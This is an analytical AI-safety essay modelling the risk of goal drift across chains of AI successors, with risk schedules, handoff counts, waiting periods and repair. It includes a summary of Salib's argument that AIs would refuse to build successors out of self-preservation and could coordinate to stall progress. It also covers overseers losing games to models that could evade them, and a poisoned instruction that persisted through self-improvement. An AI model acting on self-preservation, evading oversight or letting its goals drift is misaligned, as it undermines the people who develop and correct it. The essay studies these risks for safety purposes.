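Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, offers a helpful way to read such figures. He was interested in how anything might last forever, from a civilization to the data on a hard drive, and he defined the "years at risk" as the number of years at the first year's risk that would be as dangerous as the whole endless future. For geometric decline this is 1/(1−r). An endless chain with r = 0.9 is therefore about as risky as 10 handoffs that all carry the first handoff's risk, and one with r = 0.99 is about as risky as 100. (In his version the logarithm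 of each year's survival chance shrinks geometrically, but for small risks the difference is negligible.)

A developer can also choose a risk budget, B, and calculate the largest r that fits it. The sum stays within B if r is at most 1 − p/B. With a budget of 10% and a 1% risk at the first handoff, r can be as high as 0.9. If the first handoff's risk were 0.1%, r could be 0.99, but if it were 5%, every handoff would have to be at most half as risky as the one before.

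### The exact condition

Geometric decline works because it gives the drift probabilities a finite sum, and any other schedule with a finite sum works too. If every drift probability p_n is below 1, an endless chain has a positive chance of survival if and only if the p_n have a finite sum.

Suppose first that the sum is infinite. By the inequality above, S_N is at most exp(−(p_1 + … + p_N)). The sum in the exponent grows without limit, so S_N tends to zero.

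Now suppose that the sum is finite. Then we can choose M large enough that the chances of drift at all handoffs after M add up to at most 1/2. If a chain is still intact after handoff M, its risk of drifting later is at most that sum, so it has at least an even chance of surviving any number of further handoffs. Therefore S_N ≥ S_M/2 for every N beyond M. S_M is positive because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so the survival probability never falls below S_M/2.

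The condition that every p_n is below 1 rules out a trivial exception, in which drift is certain at one handoff. That handoff would add only 1 to the sum, but the chance of getting through all the handoffs without drift would be zero.

The proof also shows why the result gives so little reassurance by itself. Whether survival is possible depends only on the distant part of the chain, but the probability of survival depends mostly on the early part. Ten handoffs at 50% each, followed by Ord's schedule, are summable but have a survival probability of 0.09%. Scrivens, who uses summability as a definition of bounded risk, at one point describes a system that meets it as "almost surely safe", which in probability theory means safe with probability 1. Summability only guarantees a probability above zero. For example, the schedule with p = r = 0.5 is summable and has a total risk of 71%.

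The order of the drift probabilities does not affect their sum or the final chance of survival. So the chance of drift can sometimes rise from one handoff to the next, as long as the sum stays finite.

### The Borel–Cantelli lemmas

The result is closely related to two lemmas that Émile Borel and Francesco Paolo Cantelli stated in the early 20th century about how many events in an endless list occur. The first is that if the probabilities of the events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of them occur, whether or not they are independent. The second is that if the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then with probability 1 infinitely many of them occur.

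The lab whose training method is equally likely to be sound or flawed shows why. A flawed method has a 40% chance of causing drift at every handoff, and a sound one never causes it. Before we know which kind the lab has, the chance that its method would cause drift at any given handoff is 20%, counting handoffs after the chain has already drifted. These chances add up to infinity, yet there is a 50% chance that drift never happens. The second lemma doesn't apply because the handoffs aren't independent, since they all depend on whether the method is flawed.

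The condition on p_n gives the right answer in this case because each p_n is conditional on all earlier handoffs having been clean. The lab's drift probabilities are 20%, 15%, 10.6% and so on, and they add up to about 0.65. Eventually each is almost exactly 0.6 times the one before, so a lab's drift probabilities can shrink almost geometrically even if it has improved nothing.

The first lemma alone guarantees only that the number of drifts is finite, and even one drift may be enough to spoil the chain. Proving a positive chance of no drift at all requires the argument about the part of the chain after handoff M.

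In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) use the same arithmetic for a system that changes itself only when a statistical test indicates that the change is an improvement. The chance that the system ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement is at most the sum of the tests' allowed error rates. The tests don't have to be independent, but each must be valid given everything that came before it. Wu and colleagues note that a nonzero chance of error at every attempt does not imply eventual failure, because the chances can have a finite sum.

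### Slower schedules that still work

Geometric decline is sufficient but not necessary. The easiest counterexample is 1/(n(n+1)), which equals 1/n − 1/(n+1). When we add the terms, everything cancels except the first 1, so the infinite sum is exactly 1. The sum of 1/n² is also finite, because each term is at most twice the corresponding term of 1/(n(n+1)). It equals π²/6, or about 1.645. Wu and colleagues suggest both schedules for dividing a fixed total among an unlimited number of tests.

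We can find the boundary with the same doubling argument that showed the harmonic sum to be infinite. Let block k run from handoff 2^k to handoff 2^(k+1) − 1.

- Under 1/n, every block adds about 0.69, so the sum is infinite.
- Under 1/n², each block adds about half as much as the previous one. The schedule is in effect geometric, but with doublings of the chain in place of single handoffs.
- Under 1/(n ln n), block k adds about 1/k. The blocks themselves now form a harmonic sum, which is infinite.
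- Under 1/(n ln² n), where ln² n means the square of ln n, block k adds about 1.44/k², and the sum is finite.

*Decimal expansion of Sum_{n>=2} 1/(n log(n)^2)* (Cami, 2006) gives that last sum, starting from n = 2, as about 2.10974. One can use this number to scale the schedule to any total.

The table shows the chance of drift under various schedules when each schedule's chances add up to 10%, which keeps the total risk between 9.5% and 10%. The entries are chances in a million, so 10,000 means 1%. Since ln 1 is zero, the logarithmic schedule uses n+1 in place of n.

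| Schedule | Handoff 1 | Handoff 10 | Handoff 100 | Handoff 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, r = 0.9 | 10,000 | 3,874 | 0.30 | 2 × 10^−42 |
| Geometric, r = 0.99 | 1,000 | 914 | 370 | 0.044 |
| 1/n² | 60,793 | 608 | 6.1 | 0.061 |
| 1/(n(n+1)) | 50,000 | 909 | 9.9 | 0.10 |
| 1/(n ln² n), shifted by one | 49,328 | 749 | 22 | 0.99 |
| Constant, for a chain of 1,000 handoffs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

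At handoff 100, the 1/n² schedule allows about 20 times as much risk as geometric decline with r = 0.9, and the logarithmic schedule allows about 75 times as much. Geometric decline with r = 0.99 allows far more than any of these, but it requires a much stricter limit on the first few handoffs, where 1/n² and similar schedules use most of the risk budget. By handoff 1,000, these slower-declining schedules allow more risk than geometric decline with r = 0.99. They eventually overtake every geometric schedule, but a real chain might end before that happens.

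If the chance of drift never rises from one handoff to the next, it can be at most 10%/n at handoff n, because every earlier handoff carries at least as much risk. That limit is 1,000 in a million at handoff 100 and 100 in a million at handoff 1,000. The constant schedule reaches this limit at its last handoff.

A constant schedule is possible only because the chain ends. *What is existential security* makes this point in reply to Ord's call for continually falling risk. If humanity faces an insurmountable limit in a trillion years, a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1%. A harmonic schedule also works for a chain of known length. If the chances of drift over 1,000 handoffs sum to 10%, they would fall from 1.34% at the first handoff to 0.0013% at the last.

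No summable schedule declines more slowly than all the others. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, show this by repeating one term of any schedule that allows survival, which delays the decline but multiplies the chance of survival by only one more positive factor. Adding another logarithm also slows the decline, and the resulting schedule, 1/(n ln n (ln ln n)²), is still summable, though no calculation could show this by adding up terms. Its sum is about 38.4, and according to Wilson (2006), in *Decimal expansion of Sum_{k>=3} 1/(k log k (log log k)^2)*, adding terms until the total was right to two decimal places would take 10^(3.14 × 10^86) of them.

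### What geometric decline offers

Geometric schedules are still convenient. Their total has a simple formula, and the sum of the remaining chances shrinks by the same factor, r, at every handoff. After N handoffs without drift, it is r^N times the original sum. With r = 0.9 and an original sum of 10%, that leaves 3.5% after 10 handoffs and 0.0003% after 100. The remaining sum halves about every 6.6 handoffs.

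Under 1/(n(n+1)), the remaining sum after N handoffs is 10%/(N+1), so halving it takes roughly twice as many handoffs. The remaining sum falls much more slowly under the logarithmic schedule, where halving it requires squaring the number of handoffs. It is 1.9% after 10 handoffs, 1.0% after 100 and 0.23% after a billion.

A geometric schedule also has the same rule for every builder. The next handoff must be at most r times as risky as the last, and a builder can follow this rule without knowing how long the chain already is. Under the 1/n² schedule, the risk must fall by 75% after the first handoff, 17% after the tenth and only 2% after the hundredth. Under the harmonic schedule, it falls by 50%, 9% and 1% at those points. So knowing that each handoff is safer than the last is not enough to tell whether the total risk is bounded, and around the hundredth handoff the answer could depend on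 whether the risk falls by 1% or 2%.

Ord thinks that cutting existential risk by a tenth every century may not take more and more effort, because some work, such as building institutions to manage the risks, also reduces the danger in many later centuries. A better method of checking a successor's goals could likewise help at many later handoffs, but only if it still worked on more capable systems.

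One can calculate the effort for backup copies. If each copy has a 10% chance of being lost in a given period, independently of the others, and survivors replace the lost ones, then the chance of losing all n copies at once is 0.1^n. Eubanks considers adding one copy per period, which makes this chance decline geometrically. Starting from one copy, this gives an 89% chance of lasting forever, but it requires 1,000 copies by period 1,000. Sandberg and Armstrong prove that the number of copies needs to grow only logarithmically. For example, starting with three copies and adding two more whenever the number of periods reaches another power of ten requires only nine copies at period 1,000. The chance of lasting forever is then 99%, higher than with the faster schedule because the initial risk is lower.

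They also find that if the risk to a single copy already falls as 1/t, one backup is enough, since the chance of losing both copies falls as 1/t². The equivalent for AI handoffs would be a second safeguard that improves at the same rate as the first and fails independently of it. Independence is the harder of these to achieve. According to both papers, a constant risk to all the copies at once makes permanent survival impossible, and checks on AI systems could have a similar weakness if they share a blind spot.

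Even if the chance of drift shrinks geometrically, the total is very sensitive to r when r is close to 1. A lab that starts at 1% and believes r is 0.9 expects the chances to sum to 10%, but they sum to 20% if r is actually 0.95 and to 50% if it is 0.98. The error would be hard to detect from the early handoffs. At the fifth, the chance of drift would be 0.66% with r = 0.9 and 0.81% with r = 0.95, and telling those apart would take thousands of trials.

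The decline could also stop. Suppose the chance of drift starts at 1% and falls by a tenth at each handoff until it reaches a floor of 0.001% at about the 67th handoff. Over 500 handoffs, the floor adds about 0.4 percentage points to the 10% that the chances would otherwise sum to. Over 10,000 handoffs, it roughly doubles the sum.

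## How many handoffs would a fast takeoff contain, and how much risk may each carry?

A chain that ends can carry the same chance of drift at every handoff and still stay within a risk budget. If each of N handoffs has a drift probability of p, the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to the allowed total, R, and solving for p gives

p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/N)

For small R, each handoff may carry a risk of about R/N. The exact limit always lies between R/N and −ln(1−R)/N, which are only about 5% apart when R = 10%. A developer who divides the risk budget by the number of handoffs will therefore set a limit slightly stricter than necessary.

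| Handoffs, N | Allowed chance for R = 1% | Allowed chance for R = 10% | Allowed chance for R = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20% | 2.1% | 12.9% |
| 50 | 0.020% | 0.21% | 1.4% |
| 500 | 0.0020% | 0.021% | 0.14% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 7 in 10 billion |

Making the chain of handoffs ten times longer lowers the risk each handoff may carry by about as much as cutting the total risk budget from 10% to 1%. People might disagree about the right budget by a factor of ten or a hundred, but the range of possible values for N, the number of handoffs, is much wider.

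### Is an equal split the best use of the budget?

How much risk each handoff may carry depends on how much effort it takes to make that handoff safer. Suppose halving the chance of drift always takes the same effort, whether from 8% to 4% or from 0.2% to 0.1%, and whether early or late in the chain. The total effort then depends only on the product of all the drift probabilities, and a larger product takes less effort. So the developer wants the largest product that a fixed sum of those probabilities allows.

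If two handoffs have different chances of goal drift, a and b, replacing both with their average keeps the sum the same but raises the product by ((a−b)/2)². For example, replacing 3% and 1% with 2% and 2% raises the product from 0.0003 to 0.0004. Any unequal split can therefore be improved, so the equal split is the least demanding.

When the number of handoffs is known, reducing the allowed risk geometrically is needlessly strict and can take much more safety work than splitting it equally. Suppose that without any safety work every handoff would have a 10% chance of drift, and that the chances over 50 handoffs may add up to 10%. An equal split allows 0.2% at each handoff, which takes 282 halvings of the drift probability, summed over all handoffs. A geometric schedule with r = 0.9 and the same total starts at about 1% and ends at 0.006%, which takes 352 halvings. Over 500 handoffs, the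 equal split takes about 4,500 halvings and the geometric schedule about 20,600, because the allowed chance of drift falls to about 10^−25 by the last handoff.

If halving the chance of drift takes the same effort at every handoff, total effort is lowest when all handoffs carry equal risk. This holds even if later handoffs start out more dangerous, though they then need more halvings to reach the same level. If the effort per halving differs between handoffs, the plan with the least total effort gives each handoff a share of the risk in proportion to that effort, so a handoff where halving takes twice as much effort should carry twice the risk. If safety work gets harder as systems become more capable, the chance of drift rises over the least-effort schedule. A geometric decline in risk minimizes total effort only if the effort per halving also falls geometrically.

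A developer who doesn't know N can still use a constant chance if the budget applies to the risk averaged over possible chain lengths. The allowed chance per handoff is then roughly the budget divided by the mean length. If the chain is equally likely to have 5 or 500 handoffs, the mean is 252.5, and a 10% budget allows about 0.04% per handoff. But if the chain turns out to have 500 handoffs, the total risk is 18%. To stay within the budget for every possible length, the developer has to use a summable schedule.

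### How many handoffs?

Forecasters usually give dates for a takeoff, not numbers of handoffs, so we have to infer N from what they describe. The scenario *AI 2027* (Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025) follows a fictional company's models from Agent-1 to Agent-5, which takes four handoffs in about two years. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) assumes that once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would pass before Anthropic could no longer stop the process, though he adds that six may be a gross overestimate.

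Another approach is to divide the length of the takeoff by the time between models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a median date of July 2027 for AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted the group's model and got February 2029. Most of the difference comes from the assumed rate at which AI gets better at judging whether results that look good in experiments have real value. With the AI Futures Project's faster rate, the adapted model gives June 2027.

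OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex two months later. If a new model came out every two months from December 2026, a chain would have three or four handoffs by July 2027 and 13 by February 2029. This count could be too high, because companies often make several releases from one pretraining run (the long first stage of training), or too low if releases speed up.

If AI systems instead improve themselves through small automated updates, there are far more handoffs. One update a day gives about 220 handoffs by July 2027 and 800 by February 2029. A system would have to make about 50 modifications every second to reach Yudkowsky's billion before July 2027.

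| What counts as a handoff | N | Allowed chance per handoff for R = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A numbered model in *AI 2027* | 4 | 2.6% |
| A Claude generation, as Häggström assumes | 6 | 1.7% |
| A release every two months until February 2029 | 13 | 0.81% |
| A daily update until July 2027 | 220 | 0.048% |
| A daily update until February 2029 | 800 | 0.013% |
| An hourly update until February 2029 | 19,000 | 0.0006% |
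| One of a billion code changes | 1 billion | 0.00000001% |

Counting smaller steps doesn't by itself add risk. The count of 800 implies more total risk than the count of 13 only if the risk per step shrinks proportionally less than the step size.

### Handoffs as the clock

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence on how fast a leading company is improving its models. It estimates that the pace has doubled, but the uncertainty is wide. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The benchmark estimate is 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from all developers.

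A faster pace can leave the number of handoffs unchanged. Suppose it takes 12 generations to get from today's models to some target, which would have taken two years at the old pace. At double the pace it takes one year, and at 1.4 times the pace about 17 months. If each handoff has a 0.5% chance of drift, the chance of reaching the target without drift is 94.2% at all three paces. Doubling the pace nearly doubles the risk per year, from 3% to 5.8%, but it also halves the time needed to reach the target.

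The company could also keep releasing models at the old intervals and make each improvement twice as large. That would take only six handoffs, but each successor would differ more from its builder.

We should measure the risk of drift per handoff rather than per month, because a model that spends an extra month on a server without further training has not gone through another handoff. Other dangers, such as the theft or misuse of a dangerous model, do grow with time. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the chance of catastrophe as a hazard that accumulates over time. Moving computing power from capability research to safety research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives, but it also lengthens the exposure at each capability level, so a slower chain is not necessarily safer.

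The choice of clock matters most if generation times shrink. Suppose the first successor takes six months to build and each one after that takes half as long as the last. The total time is 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months, the same geometric sum as before, so an infinite number of handoffs would fit into one year.

The total risk stays bounded if the risk per month is constant, because the time between handoffs halves at each step and the chance of drift halves with it. But if each handoff carries the same risk, however small, drift is certain by the end of the year, because the shrinking intervals fit an unlimited number of handoffs into that year.

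Drift becomes certain only at the very end of the year, though. When about an hour is left, the chain has completed 13 handoffs, and with a 1% chance of drift at each, there is still an 88% chance that none has occurred. With less than a second left, the chain has completed 25 handoffs, and that chance is 78%. All the remaining risk falls in the last second, when successors would have to train in a fraction of a second.

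A real process has some minimum generation time. If that minimum is one day, the halving continues for eight handoffs, which take almost the whole year, and then the chain adds one handoff a day. The halving contributes few handoffs, so the total depends mostly on how short the minimum is and how long the chain runs after reaching it.

Generation times also might not keep halving. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the overall pace of progress. That progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so algorithmic progress would have to be two to three times as fast. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If these two inputs matter about equally, labor would have to speed up by the square of that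 factor, or four to nine times.

The easiest discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra estimates that the necessary speed-up today is perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. On Cotra's assumptions, each further doubling of the pace would take at least another fourfold increase in effective labor. She thinks the acceleration could still compound very fast, since better models supply the extra labor, and a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

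### Many small steps or a few large ones?

Suppose the chance of drift at a handoff depends on how much more capable the successor is than its builder, and grows as the size of the jump to the power a. If a single jump over the whole distance has a chance k of drift, then each of N equal steps has a chance of k/N^a, and the chances add up to

k × N^(1−a)

If a is above 1, the sum falls as N grows, which makes many small steps safer than a few large ones. If a is below 1, the sum rises as N grows, so a few large steps are safer. If a is exactly 1, the number of steps makes no difference.

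Suppose a single jump with a 16% chance of drift is split into four equal steps. With a = 2, each step has a 1% chance of drift, and the sum is 4%. With a = 1, each step has a 4% chance, and the sum is still 16%. With a = 0.5, each step has an 8% chance, and the sum is 32%.

Either kind of exponent is plausible. A builder may understand a slightly better successor quite well but a far better one hardly at all, which would make large jumps disproportionately dangerous. But some errors, such as a bug in the training code, could happen in any training run, however little the successor improves. The exponent also depends on the scale used to measure jumps, since a jump that is small in benchmark points might be large in computing power.

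A combination of the two seems more likely than either alone. Suppose each handoff has a fixed 0.04% chance of drift, plus a chance that grows with the square of the jump and would be 16% if a single handoff covered the whole distance. Over N equal handoffs, the fixed part adds up to 0.04% times N, and the other part to 16% divided by N. The sum is lowest at N = 20, where each part contributes 0.8%. Beyond 20 handoffs, the fixed part grows faster than the other part shrinks.

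*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calculates the best number of steps for a related chain, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on. The paper treats each step as a game between the overseer and the model it oversees. The chance of winning comes from Elo ratings, which are used in chess. A player with a lead of D points wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, as in the survival formula.

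In one of their illustrative settings, the final model is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability and would lead it by 300 points in the oversight game. Both sides' game ratings rise at the same rate as their general ability, so an overseer facing a model of equal ability would lead by 200 points. Dividing the 500-point gap into n equal steps gives the stronger model a lead of 500/n − 200 points at each step.

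| Steps, n | Stronger model's lead | Success at each step | Success at all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | −33 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 5 | −100 | 64.0% | 10.7% |
| 10 | −150 | 70.3% | 3.0% |
| 20 | −175 | 73.3% | 0.2% |

Two steps are best, but they are hardly better than one. Smaller steps make each game easier, but the overseer loses 24% of the time even against a model of equal ability. Each step therefore has at least a 24% chance of failure, and a long chain is almost certain to fail. If the overseer's lead at equal ability were 800 points instead of 200, that minimum would be about 1%, three steps would be best, and the chain would succeed 93% of the time. In this example, making the overseer better at oversight helps far more than choosing the right number of steps.

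A model that could have evaded its overseer might still have had the intended goals, so a lost game does not necessarily mean that goals drifted. The calculation also treats all the steps as the same size, and a developer might do better with unequal ones.

### Slowing the handoffs

In November 2026, Anthropic took two steps to slow down its own chain. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, and rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he says that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay is mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights,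 the numbers that make up a trained model. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models.

For legislation, Amodei proposes a longer wait for frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) describe a general version, in which a company may use a model for AI research only once it is a certain number of months old. They slightly prefer a cap on the share of computing power that goes to capability research, but would ideally combine the two.

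Unlike a cap, a wait sets a minimum generation time, so generation times cannot keep shrinking toward zero. If no model may help to build a successor until 14 days after its own training, a line of successors can contain at most 26 handoffs in a year. A 60-day wait limits it to six, and a 90-day wait to four. For a total risk of 10% over the year, the allowed chance of drift per handoff would be 0.4%, 1.7% and 2.6% respectively. The limits on handoffs hold only if the rule covers every improvement, because a company could otherwise make a long series of improvements that are each too small to count as significant.

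Estimates of how long a waiting period would delay a takeoff are modest. Häggström multiplies 14 days by his six generations and gets 84 days, on the generous assumption that no progress happens during the waits. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the AI Futures Project's takeoff model and find that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. Both this delay and the 126 days in the title are much shorter than six full waits, because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

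Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates delays to earlier milestones in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A 14-day wait throughout the takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. The six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues.

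A delay affects the risk of drift only if it changes the number of handoffs or the chance of drift at each one. Suppose there are six handoffs with a 2% chance each, for a total risk of 11.4%. If Anthropic uses the extra six weeks to halve the chance at the next handoff only, the total falls to 10.5%. If the work leads to a method that halves the chance at all six, the total falls to 5.9%. The benefit of the delay therefore depends on whether what Anthropic learns still applies to later models.

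Häggström thinks this is the wrong comparison, because Anthropic could also stop building such systems. Anthropic's chain would then have no further handoffs, although other companies' chains could continue.

### Would an AI choose to build a successor?

The number of handoffs might also be small because the AI systems themselves decline to continue. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a more capable successor threatens its builder for the same reasons that a more capable AI threatens people. The builder cannot be sure that the successor will have its goals, and a successor with other goals might compete with it or destroy it. (Salib writes of AI systems fearing their successors, but only as shorthand for how such systems would act.)

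Copying the builder's goal into the successor may not help. Salib imagines an AI that gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself. A successor with the same rule would get credit only for its own paper clips, so the two would compete for steel. An AI could try to avoid this by modifying itself instead of building a separate system. In a shorter version of the argument, Salib replies that the modified AI might end up with different goals and would then want to keep them.

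Whether this stops a chain depends on which abilities AI systems acquire first. A system that can improve itself before it can recognize the danger may do so without knowing the risk, while one that has already solved alignment can do so safely, at least from its own point of view. Salib thinks it more likely that systems will recognize the danger before they can remove it, since people of ordinary intelligence can understand the problem but have not solved it. He therefore predicts that progress will stall for a time at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way." A race between AI systems could still force them all to improve, but he argues that they could cooperate to prevent a race more easily than people can.

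Salib's prediction depends on AIs having their way, which they have not had so far. People at Anthropic still decide whether to train the next Claude, and progress there has sped up. This acceleration doesn't refute his prediction, but it does mean his argument gives little protection while developers make the decision.

Even an AI that was free to choose might accept a large risk. Suppose a successor that kept the builder's goals would achieve 10% more of what the builder wants than the builder would, and one that drifted would achieve none. A builder that maximizes the expected result would go ahead if the chance of drift were below 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%. If ten builders in a row each accepted a 9% chance, the chance of no drift would be 39%. If a successor that kept the goals would achieve twice as much as the builder, the builder would accept any chance below 50%. Salib's argument is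 therefore strongest where improvement brings small gains, or where the builder is unusually cautious.

Some improvements also carry little of the danger he describes. Running the same program faster, or on more processors, doesn't change an AI's goals. A system with very simple goals might also find them easier to pass on than one with goals as complicated as people's, so the systems most willing to build successors could be the ones whose goals people would like least. If only one system was willing to continue, and the others couldn't stop it, it could eventually overtake them.

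## Does the simple chain describe real handoffs?

Nobody knows the drift probabilities for real handoffs, so people usually pick one figure, such as 1%, and apply it to every handoff. The simple chain assumes that each handoff brings a fresh chance of drift, that no later generation corrects earlier drift, and that a successor's goals have either drifted or not. Any of these assumptions could be wrong, and some of the resulting errors would overstate the total risk while others would understate it.

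### Handoffs that share a flaw

Suppose there is a probability q that a lab's training method is flawed. If it is, drift is certain at the first handoff; otherwise, no handoff causes drift. A chain of any length then survives with probability 1 − q. With q = 1%, a chain of 50 handoffs has a 99% chance of surviving, compared with 60.5% if each handoff had an independent 1% chance of causing drift. Yet in both cases, before the chain starts, the chance that the method would cause drift at any particular handoff is 1%.

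A real flaw might cause drift at some handoffs and not at others. If it exists with probability q, and then causes drift with probability f at each handoff, the chance of survival is

S_N = (1 − q) + q(1 − f)^N

The last term shrinks to zero as the chain grows, so the chance of survival approaches 1 − q. In every row of the table, q times f is 1%.

| Chance that the flaw exists, q | Chance of drift per handoff if it does, f | S_N, N = 50 | S_N, N = 500 |
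|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 2% | 68.2% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 100% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The simple chain, in the top row, has the lowest chance of survival. If the rate of drift is constant but unknown, plugging its average into the formula always underestimates the chance of survival, because chains with a low rate raise the true figure by more than chains with a high rate reduce it.

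A writer replying on LessWrong to Yudkowsky's claim about a billion self-modifications similarly argued that failures cannot be independent, since the design either has a flaw that keeps spoiling modifications or it doesn't. Several early failures would make us sure of the flaw, and ten successes at the start would make us think it less likely.

The writer added that clean handoffs are weak evidence against flaws that rarely cause drift. In the earlier example, the flaw had a 50% chance of existing and caused drift in 40% of handoffs, so ten clean handoffs almost rule it out. If it caused drift in only 0.1% of handoffs, ten clean ones would lower the chance that it exists from 50% to 49.7%, and the chance of drift during the next 1,000 handoffs would still be 31%.

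The writer recognized that none of this refutes Yudkowsky, who was talking about designs that do have such a flaw. Those designs are almost certain to fail over a billion modifications. The dependence changes the overall estimate for a lab that doesn't know whether its design has the flaw.

If a developer accepts a 10% total risk of drift over 500 handoffs, an equal split allows a 0.021% chance at each handoff. But if the training method has a 10% chance of a fatal flaw, that alone uses up the whole allowance. Reducing random errors at each handoff can't make up for it, so the developer has to find out whether the method is sound.

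### Can later generations repair the damage?

Another objection in the same LessWrong discussion was that a bug need not persist through a billion modifications without anyone finding it. If the original designers didn't solve a problem, the fourth generation or the tenth might. The objector claimed only that compounding a small chance of failure doesn't show that failure is nearly certain, not that a later generation would solve the problem.

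Somebody replied that it depends on where the bug is. If the bug affects how a system decides which changes to make, the system may be unable to find it, for instance because the bug makes the system mislabel bugs, and the system might even add more. Another participant argued that the kind of error matters too. A system that is bad at achieving things will tend to get fixed, since almost any goal is a reason to fix it, but a competent system could have any of a great many goals. A system whose goals have drifted could learn what its makers intended and treat this as just another fact about the world, without changing what it pursues.

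The poisoned Hyperagents benchmark supports the reply to some extent, because later versions kept the bad instruction even after further improvement on a clean benchmark. But that system wasn't checking for inherited faults, and people could have removed the instruction.

A model with two states shows how much repair could matter. Call a generation sound if it has the intended goals. Suppose a sound generation has a 1% chance of producing a drifted successor, and a drifted generation has a 20% chance of producing a sound one. If x_n is the chance that the generation after n handoffs is sound, then

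x_(n+1) = 0.99 x_n + 0.20 (1 − x_n)

The chance x_n that a generation is sound settles where x_(n+1) equals x_n, which gives x = 0.20/0.21, or 95.2%. On average, the chain has 100 sound generations in a row and then five drifted ones. After 500 handoffs, there is a 99.3% chance that drift has happened at some point but a 95.2% chance that the current generation is sound.

Whether that is reassuring depends on how much harm a drifted generation can do before the repair. If a single drifted generation would cause a catastrophe, the 99.3% is the figure that matters. The simple chain in effect assumes either that one drifted generation is enough for a catastrophe or that all drift is permanent.

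Now suppose that one drift in ten is permanent, perhaps because it damages the system's ability to recognize faults. (A commenter on LessWrong compared this to a space probe that its operators can reprogram only by radio, where one bad upload could make the probe ignore all later signals.) Each handoff from a sound generation then has a 1% × 10% = 0.1% chance of causing permanent drift. This risk accumulates to 38% over 500 handoffs. Compounding 0.1% at every handoff would give 39%, which is slightly too high because about a twentieth of the time the chain has already drifted but may still be repaired.

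Drift could also become permanent gradually, as a drifted system gained influence or people came to depend on it. Suppose that at each handoff after a drift, the drift has a 1% chance of becoming irreversible and a 20% chance of being repaired. It will then end in repair 20 times out of 21. In general, if L is the chance per handoff that a drift becomes irreversible and r is the chance that it is repaired, the share of drifts that become irreversible is L/(L + r).

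| Repair chance per handoff | Share of drifts that become irreversible | Share × 1% chance of drift | Risk of irreversible drift over 500 handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1% | 96.0% |
| 5% | 16.7% | 0.17% | 50.8% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 0.048% | 20.2% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 0.020% | 9.1% |

So repair has to be fast compared with the process that makes drift irreversible. If temporary drift is tolerable, an endless chain only needs the chance of permanent drift to have a finite sum over all handoffs. At each handoff, that chance is the chance of drift multiplied by the chance that the drift is permanent, so better repair could be enough even if the chance of drift never falls.

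### The basin of attraction

One reason an AI might help repair its own goals is corrigibility, which roughly means willingness to accept correction. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) uses the word broadly, for an AI that helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes and stay in control.

An agent usually prefers to build successors that share its own goals, so if those goals are slightly wrong, the error persists and later errors add to it. Christiano argues that a corrigible agent would instead want its successors to share the overseer's preferences. It might understand those preferences only roughly, but it would know that the overseer wants it to understand them better. Many slightly wrong starting points would therefore lead toward the same acceptable outcome, and he calls this range of starting points a broad basin of attraction. He compares a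 chain of AI systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, rather than someone on a balance beam who could fall off at any moment.

The idea is easy to put into numbers. Suppose each handoff can move the goals by at most one unit, and drift means being ten units away from the intended goals. If nobody corrects anything, ten errors in the same direction cause drift. If each builder first removes a tenth of the error it inherited, the distance after n handoffs is at most

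10 × (1 − 0.9^n)

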